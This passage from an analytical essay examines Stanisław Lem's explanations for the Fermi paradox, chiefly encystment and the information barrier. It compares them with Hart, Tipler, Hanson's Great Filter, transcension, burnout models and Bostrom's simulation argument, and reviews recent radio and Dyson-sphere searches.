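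Whether the observer sees anything depends on how much energy the artificial world needs. In Chapter 7 Lem imagines one that runs on a machine the size of ten Moons, probably powered by a star cluster (pp. 292–293). Its waste heat would make it more conspicuous than a Dyson sphere. A modest artificial world could stay hidden quite easily, since a civilization that used a million times as much energy as humanity does today would need only about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ of the Sun's output. Encystment therefore explains the silence if civilizations both turn inward and limit their energy use, but Lem argues only that they turn inward.

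A civilization loses if it finds no remedy and has to give up one field of research after another. Lem suggests that some may already be unable to spare the resources for astronomy. He himself raises the objection that the sciences depend on each other, so a civilization that neglects physics will damage its medicine too, and one that can protect itself from disturbances in its star may die of an epidemic. He replies that specialization is possible even if it is harmful, and points to the military spending of his own time. The early choices become harder to reverse as the centuries pass. A society may end up restricting births and the choice of profession, and go through long cycles of rise and decline.

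Losing would explain why many civilizations neither send signals nor listen for them. But Lem also says some of the losers specialize in astroengineering (p. 88), and we should be able to see those civilizations. Of his three outcomes, only the draw always leads to silence, and only if energy use stays low.

### The case against the Dyson sphere

The end of discovery also need not mean the end of growth. Lem argues that a civilization needs information before it can use a new source of energy. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the 19th century, he says, humanity would probably never have reached nuclear power (p. 82). This is plausible for sources that nobody yet understands, but a civilization that already knows how to collect sunlight can get more by building more of the same equipment. Lem thought existing theory would keep technology expanding for another hundred years or so,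 but a civilization could go on repeating what it can already do for much longer.

So he needs a separate reason why civilizations would not surround their stars with collectors, and he offers several in a long note on pages 375 to 378. His main target is the motive. Dyson, as Lem presents him, assumed that population growth would force every civilization to build a sphere. Its inner surface would be about a billion times that of the Earth and could hold a billion times as many people. (The English text gives this as "three to eight trillion" people, which is far too few. The Polish word *trylion* means $10^{18}$, the right size for the result, and the translator probably kept the word without converting the number.)

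Lem objects that the sphere would only postpone the need for birth control. At the growth rate of the 1960s, about 2 percent a year, a population grows a billionfold in little more than a thousand years. The inhabitants would lose the planets, the night sky and any landscape, since the shell would have to be thin and uniform. They would also have to spend their lives near their birthplace, because any attractive spot would draw hundreds of millions of tourists. Lem also doubts that so many beings could share one culture. The largest self-organizing system he knows of is the human brain, with some twelve billion neurons, and he expects a system beyond a certain size to break up. He says a civilization that gave up so much for the freedom to reproduce would have reduced the idea of progress to absurdity.

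Lem adds that the Dyson sphere is physically impossible, citing a 1963 article by the astronomer W. D. Davidov, who found that neither a shell nor a set of rings or domes would hold together. This is a good objection to a solid structure, but Dyson had already explained that he meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, which would give off the same heat.

The argument about population is convincing, but a civilization could build a sphere for reasons other than housing people, and Lem gives one at the start of the same note. He writes that every civilization probably tries to increase its information and energy supply as fast as it can, that he can think of no reason why it would stop wanting to, and that interstellar flight would make it especially greedy for energy. He also says that information and energy can grow exponentially while the population stays roughly stable. This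 much weakens his attack on Dyson, since a civilization with a small, stable population might still want all the power of its star.

### Other kinds of intelligence

Between his hypotheses and the final section of Chapter 3, Lem gives his personal opinion in a few pages titled "Votum Separatum", Latin for a dissenting vote (pp. 67–71). He says that until then he has behaved like a judge who keeps to the articles of the law. He had accepted, among other assumptions, that civilizations typically develop technology, because ours did and we have no other example (p. 65), but in his dissent he allows himself to doubt this.

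Lem defines intelligence as a regulator that uses acquired knowledge to cope with disturbances. This definition doesn't require machines or the conquest of nature. Humans industrialized with coal, which the Earth happened to have stored in buried forests. On a planet without coal, discoveries would at least have come in a different order. The inhabitants of a world too turbulent to control might develop biology before physics and rebuild their own bodies to suit their surroundings. Any species adapts, but these beings would do so by plan. In *Votum separatum*, Lem compares an observer who fails to recognize such behaviour as intelligent to someone who thinks all trees are conifers and so finds no trees in an oak wood.

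Lem calls this pure speculation. He thinks the facts better support another possibility, that there is a single kind of intelligence that changes with age until it no longer resembles its earlier self, much as a child becomes an old man. He develops this possibility through the idea of the information barrier.

The two ideas do not combine well. If all civilizations meet the same barrier and respond in the same way, this could explain a universal silence. If they differ as much as Lem imagines in his dissent, many may be quiet, but it is more likely that some are not. Beings who can redesign their own bodies might even live in space more easily than humans would. Lem accepts on page 56 that there are various paths of development, some of them expansive.

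### What if a few keep expanding?

Lem argued that a few long-lived survivors would be enough to refute the idea that all civilizations destroy themselves. By the same reasoning, a few civilizations that keep expanding would refute the idea that all of them turn inward. *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies* divides proposed solutions into those in which civilizations stay at home, which must hold for civilizations in general, and those that assume expansion, which need only a non-negligible fraction of civilizations to expand.

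How much this weakens Lem's explanation depends on which of his statements one takes. In the note that favours isolation, he says he chose it as the book's dominant hypothesis (p. 373). In "Future Prospects", which he wrote later, he prefers a probabilistic barrier (p. 73). On this view, civilizations develop along similar lines up to roughly our present stage and then diverge, and only a very small fraction keep up exponential growth. He contrasts this with a "mysterious 'prohibition'" that no effort could overcome. He also supposes that only some planetary systems have life, fewer have civilizations, and fewer still have civilizations whose works are visible across the universe.

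The probabilistic barrier is easier to believe than universal isolation because it allows for exceptions, but the exceptions should be visible. The formula for survivors also applies here, with $p$ now standing for the chance that a civilization keeps expanding. For an even chance that nobody in the galaxy does so, the barrier must stop the following shares:

| Civilizations that have arisen in the galaxy | Share the barrier must stop |
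|---|---|
| 1 billion | 99.99999993 percent |
| 1 million | 99.99993 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.93 percent |
| 20 | 96.6 percent |

With a billion civilizations, Lem's barrier has to be as strict as the universal death sentence that he dismissed as fatalism.

Lem could reply that all civilizations share a cause for withdrawal. War depends on politics, which he had shown could easily have been different, whereas he says on page 66 that the end of rapid growth follows from the structure of the world. This difference is real, but the information barrier is a weaker limit than his argument needs. Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, claims a limit that is strong enough, because the definition of life or intelligence itself would imply an upper limit on the growth of civilizations, whatever their resources or biology. Every civilization may well meet the information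 barrier, but Lem lets each one choose a strategy afterwards, and some of those strategies leave it visible.

Another reply is that expansion may be only a phase. Gros argues in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* that the usual argument depends on the ad hoc assumption that a civilization once dedicated to expansion remains so forever. Without that assumption, the galaxy could contain a substantial and stable population of expanding civilizations that have not filled it. This fits Lem's view that civilizations turn inward after less than 20,000 years of rapid growth. At 1 percent of the speed of light, a civilization could spread about 200 light-years in that time and reach more than 100,000 stars.

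Its colonies might not turn inward with it, however, because each would have its own population and could start again. Suppose a settlement founds $m$ others on average before it loses interest. The expansion is certain to die out only if $m$ is no greater than 1. If $m$ is 1.1 and the number of daughter settlements follows a Poisson distribution, about 18 percent of expansions never die out. Lem would therefore have to explain why settlements found no more than one other on average. The information barrier doesn't explain this, since founding another colony requires no new science. The abandoned settlements would also have to be hard to find. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* similarly says that if a civilization once colonized the whole galaxy, it must have collapsed without leaving any evidence that we have detected.

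Lem could also say that expanding civilizations exist but we do not recognize them. In *His Master's Voice*, as Centauri Dreams points out, the source of the neutrino signal has existed for at least a billion years before anyone builds a suitable detector, and even then people discover it by accident. This reply may be correct, but it makes the rest of his explanation unnecessary, because if we cannot recognize the works of a growing civilization, the silence gives us no reason to think that growth ends.

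Lem's best option is to suppose that fewer civilizations arise, as he partly allows on page 73. If the galaxy had only twenty, a barrier that stopped 97 percent of them would leave a fair chance of silence, and withdrawal on that scale is believable. But this gives up the claim that civilizations are common, and it is still open to Lem's own objection about older galaxies. If the other ten billion galaxies in Shklovsky's estimate had twenty civilizations each, and 3 percent kept expanding, there would be six billion expanding civilizations.

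## What later work on the Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and simulation shares with Lem

The first complete English translation of *Summa Technologiae* appeared only in 2013, after most of the well-known English-language work on the silence of the cosmos. But a Russian translation came out in 1968 and a German one in 1976, and much of Lem's fiction was available in English by the early 1980s. Later authors could have picked up his ideas from these, but resemblance alone is weak evidence that they did.

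### The missing visitors

On page 49, Lem asks why no "self-propagating machines" have reached the remote corners of our solar system. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart based an argument on a similar absence, which he called Fact A: there are no beings from other worlds on Earth now. He calculated that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between voyages. He rejected explanations based on behaviour, including the idea that civilizations turn to contemplation, because such an explanation would have to apply to every civilization at every stage of its history. He concluded that there are probably no other advanced civilizations in the galaxy.

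In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler brought self-copying probes into the argument. Each probe would make copies of itself from local materials, so the cost to its builders would not rise with the number of stars its descendants visited. Tipler estimated that such probes could explore the galaxy in under 300 million years.

Lem described the machines and asked the question more than a decade before Tipler, but he gave no timetable for their spread and drew a different conclusion. He used the absence of visitors to argue against self-destruction as an explanation, whereas Hart and Tipler used it to argue that nobody is out there. Nothing suggests that either man took the argument from Lem. Ronald Bracewell had proposed interstellar probes in 1960, and John von Neumann had worked out the theory of self-reproducing machines before that. Lem was also not the first to discuss the puzzle in print,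 since *Fermi’s Paradox* gives that credit to the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

The silence of the cosmos has become harder to explain since Lem wrote. He assumed that about as many civilizations are older than ours as younger. Ćirković cites calculations that the galaxy's Earth-like planets have a median age of 6.4 billion years, 1.9 billion more than the Earth's. This difference is many times longer than settling the galaxy would take.

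Lem certainly influenced Ćirković, who cites the 1977 Serbian edition of *Summa Technologiae*, including Lem's comments on Shklovsky and von Hoerner. In his later book *The Great Silence*, quoted in *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), Ćirković distinguishes the absence of visitors on Earth from a stronger paradox, the absence of any "intentional activities or manifestations or traces" of other civilizations anywhere we can observe. Hart started from the absence of visitors, whereas the missing signals and miracles that Lem discusses belong to the stronger paradox.

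Ćirković also turned an objection of Lem's into a general test. Following a 1983 review by David Brin, he prefers explanations that need few independent causes. Nuclear self-destruction does badly because it needs a separate cause on every planet, and a gamma-ray burst does better. Lem's own explanation is also weak by this test, and Ćirković makes the same criticism of more recent proposals in which civilizations stay compact.

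One of those proposals, which he made with Robert Bradbury, is that advanced societies make their computing as efficient as possible, which favours cold places far from the galaxy's centre. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, so it is about 110 times lower at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty intergalactic space, than at 300 kelvin. Lem's account of encystment never explained why a civilization in an artificial world would keep its energy use low. This proposal offers a reason, although the civilization could also use the saved energy for more computing.

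### The Great Filter

In "Future Prospects", Lem describes a series of stages, each reached by fewer planets than the one before. In *The Great Filter*, the American economist Robin Hanson (1998) used a similar series to draw a conclusion about the human future. His nine steps run from a suitable star system through reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life and tool-using animals to our present stage, and then to an explosion of colonization. We see no such explosion, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. Hanson calls the total difficulty the Great Filter.

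Let $p_{\text{past}}$ be the chance that a star system produces a civilization like ours, and $p_{\text{future}}$ the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand visibly. With $N$ star systems, the expected number of visible expansions is the product of the three, and since we see none, it should not be much more than one:

$$N \, p_{\text{past}} \, p_{\text{future}} \lesssim 1.$$

Hanson takes $N$ to be $10^{21}$, the same as Shklovsky's figure for observable stars. If one system in a thousand reaches our stage, at most about one civilization in $10^{18}$ can go on to expand. If only one system in $10^{21}$ reaches our stage, the silence places no limit on our prospects. So if the past steps were easy, a step ahead of us must be hard. Hanson concludes that finding life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news, because it would rule out one of the past steps that might have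 been the hard one.

Lem wanted to see other civilizations because seeing them would show humanity something about its future, but he didn't work out what their absence implies in this way. He also thought it inexplicable that life should develop successfully for millions of years and then fail within several dozen centuries (p. 48). Hanson explains why we can infer little from the long success. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. On the rare occasions when all five open in time, the last three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average. Somebody who saw only those occasions could not tell the ten-hour lock from the hundred-hour one. Similarly, we can't tell from the history of life on Earth how hard its steps were.

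A hard step that still lies ahead of us need not be a disaster. *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson 2021) defines the filter as whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a civilization "big and visible on astronomical scales". A civilization that withdraws into an artificial world never becomes big and visible in this sense, even if its members live there happily for a billion years. Hanson's 1998 essay likewise lists a permanent ban on colonization alongside self-destruction. Lem's third hypothesis places most of the filter ahead of us, as a change of direction rather than an extinction.

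Whether a future without expansion is bad news depends on what one hopes for. Hanson thinks it would waste most of humanity's potential. Sandberg and colleagues reject the pessimism for another reason. They argue that if life may well be extremely rare, the silence is no reason to expect a catastrophe ahead.

Hanson also answers those who expect civilizations to turn inward. He argues that even "navel-gazing virtual reality addicts" would want more matter and energy for their computers, and would want to spread out in case of a local disaster. He says that a million years of growth at historic rates, which he puts at more than 0.001 percent a year, would exhaust the computing capacity of the observable universe. At exactly 0.001 percent, a population would grow only about 22,000-fold in a million years, so his claim requires a higher rate. A rate of 0.1 percent would be ample, multiplying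 the population by about $10^{434}$.

This argument assumes enough internal competition for dissenters to leave and multiply. Hanson thinks a society would need something like a world government with control over reproduction to prevent that. Lem imagined restrictions on births in civilizations that lose the game against Nature, but not in those that choose encystment, where the restrictions would matter more to his argument. Hanson's essay does not discuss Lem and builds instead on Hart, Tipler and work on the timing of evolution.

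### Two later versions of turning inward

The futurist John Smart proposed a more extreme withdrawal in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He expects civilizations to move into "inner space", using ever smaller, denser and more efficient technology until they reach something like a black hole, which he considers ideal for computing. A young civilization's radio leakage should stop as it makes this change.

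Lem's civilization encysts because it cannot cope with everything there is to learn, and it might have chosen otherwise. In Smart's account, a civilization follows a course of development, as an embryo does. He compares this to identical twins growing up alike, and calls the rare civilizations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures".

The comparison with twins is meant to explain why every civilization would do the same thing, but twins grow alike because they share a genome. Civilizations around different stars share only the laws of physics, which allow large structures as well as small ones. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, addresses this problem by suggesting that the universe itself reproduces and that selection has shaped how intelligence develops within it. He leaves the proof to a future science of networks. The idea persists in *The Fermi paradox and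 the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), which argues that we cannot detect advanced civilizations because they have undergone an "unconstrained transcension". Smart's hypothesis resembles encystment in its result, but he derives it from evolutionary and developmental biology rather than from limits on research.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, are closer to Lem's reasoning. They start from research on cities, where a doubling of population tends to more than double wages, patents and energy use. If the resources available for growth rise as the power $\beta$ of population $N$, then, leaving out the cost of maintaining people,

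$$\frac{dN}{dt}=aN^\beta, \qquad t_{\text{cycle}}=\frac{1}{a(\beta-1)N_0^{\beta-1}}.$$

When $\beta$ is greater than 1, the population becomes infinite after the finite time $t_{\text{cycle}}$. Resources run out before then, so a city needs a major innovation to restart the process. It then begins with a larger population $N_0$ and has less time before the next crisis. Wong and Bartlett suppose that digital communication turns a whole planet into one such city. Eventually the crises come faster than the civilization can innovate, and it collapses, which they call burnout. A civilization that understands the danger in time may instead give up growth and aim for homeostasis, which they call an awakening.

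In both theories, growth creates problems faster than a civilization can deal with them, and homeostasis is the alternative. Wong and Bartlett also mention that virtual spaces might absorb people's attention and turn civilization "inward". But Lem expected science to slow down as it ran out of researchers, whereas Wong and Bartlett expect change to speed up until there is no time to respond. They do not mention Lem in their text. They think their work may provide a theoretical foundation for *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*.

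If $\beta$ is about 1.2, as it is for cities, the equation predicts that crises become more frequent only slowly as the population grows. If nothing else changes, the population must grow 100,000-fold to cut the time between crises to a tenth, which for humanity would mean about 800 trillion people. Wong and Bartlett suggest that digital connections might raise $\beta$, and at $\beta=2$ a tenfold increase would be enough. They do not measure $\beta$ for a planet, and they say there is no evidence yet that their hypothesis is true.

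Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object to generalizing from cities to civilizations. The pattern is not universal even among cities: in India, $\beta$ for crime is about 0.87, so larger cities have less crime per person. They also point out that when Babylon and the western Roman Empire fell, other societies took over their resources and knowledge. Governments can also learn from one another's crises. Their objection requires only that a non-negligible share of civilizations avoid the two outcomes. Lem faced the same difficulty.

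### Artificial worlds and the simulation argument

Lem examined artificial worlds in far more detail in Chapters 6 and 7 than in his account of encystment. Chapter 6 introduces phantomatics, the production of experiences that the subject cannot tell from reality. A machine reads the signals leaving the brain and sends back matching sensations, so when the subject turns his head, the view changes accordingly. This two-way connection distinguishes phantomatics from film. The experience could include a false ending, in which the subject seems to take off the equipment and go home but is still attached to the machine.

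In phantomatics a real person receives false sensations. Chapter 7 goes further and describes worlds whose inhabitants exist only as processes inside a machine. These worlds would have their own laws of nature, and their inhabitants could not leave. The designers could provide an afterlife, so that a religious belief would be true in that world.

Lem had already asked whether we might be such beings ourselves. In a 1961 story, his space traveller Ijon Tichy visits Professor Corcoran, who keeps electronic minds in boxes and feeds them the sensations of an ordinary life. Corcoran suspects that he too is a mind in a box in somebody else's laboratory.

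The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this suspicion into an argument about probability in 2003. He assumed that a suitable computer program could be conscious, and estimated that simulating the mental history of humankind would take $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform $10^{42}$ a second, so a single advanced civilization could run an enormous number of such simulations. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilizations that reach this stage, $f_I$ the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and $\bar N$ the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who are simulated is

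$$f_{\text{sim}}=\frac{f_P f_I \bar N}{f_P f_I \bar N+1}.$$

If 1 percent of civilizations reach the stage, 1 percent of those are interested, and each of these runs a million simulations, there are 100 simulated histories for every real one, and 99 percent of people are simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations reach the stage, almost none that reach it run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. The last step assumes that people who cannot tell whether they are simulated should set their confidence by the proportion of people who are.

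Lem argues that artificial worlds are possible and that their inhabitants might not be able to detect them, but he doesn't compare the number of minds inside with the number outside. Corcoran's suspicion rests on analogy. Without that comparison, Lem's worlds show that we could be wrong about reality, which philosophers had known since Descartes, but give no reason to think it likely.

Lem could have influenced the debate through "Non Serviam", his story about beings who live inside a computer. It appeared in English in 1979, and Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted it in their anthology *The Mind's I* in 1981. But Bostrom's paper does not cite Lem, and the central step of its argument is not in the story.

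Lem's encystment puts other civilizations inside artificial worlds, but if Bostrom's third possibility is true, we are inside one, and the silence may be a feature of our simulation. *Fermi's Paradox* compares this to a model of the Sun's interior that leaves out the other stars. A single cause would then explain the whole silence, but Ćirković regards such hypotheses as a last resort because they are so hard to test.

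### Civilizations that made the laws of physics

Lem's answer in "The New Cosmogony", an invented Nobel lecture, is almost the opposite of encystment. In the lecture, the first civilizations arose billions of years ago, far apart, and grew powerful enough to change the laws of physics around them. When their regions of influence met, they had to make their laws compatible. The physics we know is the present state of this "Game". The limit on the speed of light and the expansion of the universe keep the players apart and make it hard for them to form alliances.

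On this account, astronomers find no miracles because they look for exceptions to the laws of nature, when the laws themselves are the engineering. This is the extreme case of the problem of recognition. The idea also avoids the main objection to encystment, because later civilizations need not all make the same choice once a few early ones have settled the matter for everyone. But Lem presented the Game as fiction, and any observation that fits ordinary physics fits it equally well, so nothing could count in its favour over the simpler view.

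### Searches since Lem

Lem expected the continued failure of radio searches to count for more as instruments improved, and the searches have advanced enormously since Drake's. SETI@home used volunteers' computers to analyse data that the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico had recorded over 14 years, covering almost all the sky visible to it. David Anderson and colleagues described the analysis in 2025. The University of California, Berkeley, reported in January 2026 that the project had produced 12 billion detections, which the team reduced to about 100 worth observing again with the FAST telescope in China. None was confirmed as a signal from another civilization.

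The search covered only a narrow band around 1,420 megahertz, the natural frequency of hydrogen, so it would have missed a civilization that transmitted at another frequency. In his Centauri Dreams essay, Ćirković draws the related lesson from *His Master's Voice* that our ability to detect signals grows in jumps, as new kinds of instrument appear.

In December 2025 the Breakthrough Listen project pointed the Green Bank Telescope at 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the solar system, and found no artificial signal from a transmitter stronger than about 0.1 watts. This is little evidence about whether Lem's self-propagating machines exist, because the search covered only one object and such machines could be silent.

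Project Hephaistos is the largest recent search for Dyson spheres. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported examining about five million stars for excess infrared radiation and finding seven candidates, all small red stars. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of the seven. In 2025 they published sharper radio images showing that one of these sources was an active galaxy in the background. Dust in such a galaxy could produce the excess infrared, and they think similar galaxies may account for the other candidates.

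If all seven are false alarms, and the search would have noticed any sphere in the sample, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about 1 star in 1.7 million has one. That would still allow up to 90,000 spheres in a galaxy of 150 billion stars. Even if each of Lem's 1,000 long-lived civilizations had built a sphere around its own star, a random sample of five million stars would have only about a 3 percent chance of including one. The result is therefore strong evidence against civilizations that have enclosed a large share of the galaxy's stars, but very weak evidence against a few that have each enclosed only their own.

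Searches of other galaxies have a similar limit. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that gave off more than 85 percent of its starlight as waste heat. The search would have missed a civilization that had enclosed a million stars in a galaxy of 100 billion, because it would have turned only about a thousandth of a percent of the galaxy's starlight into waste heat.
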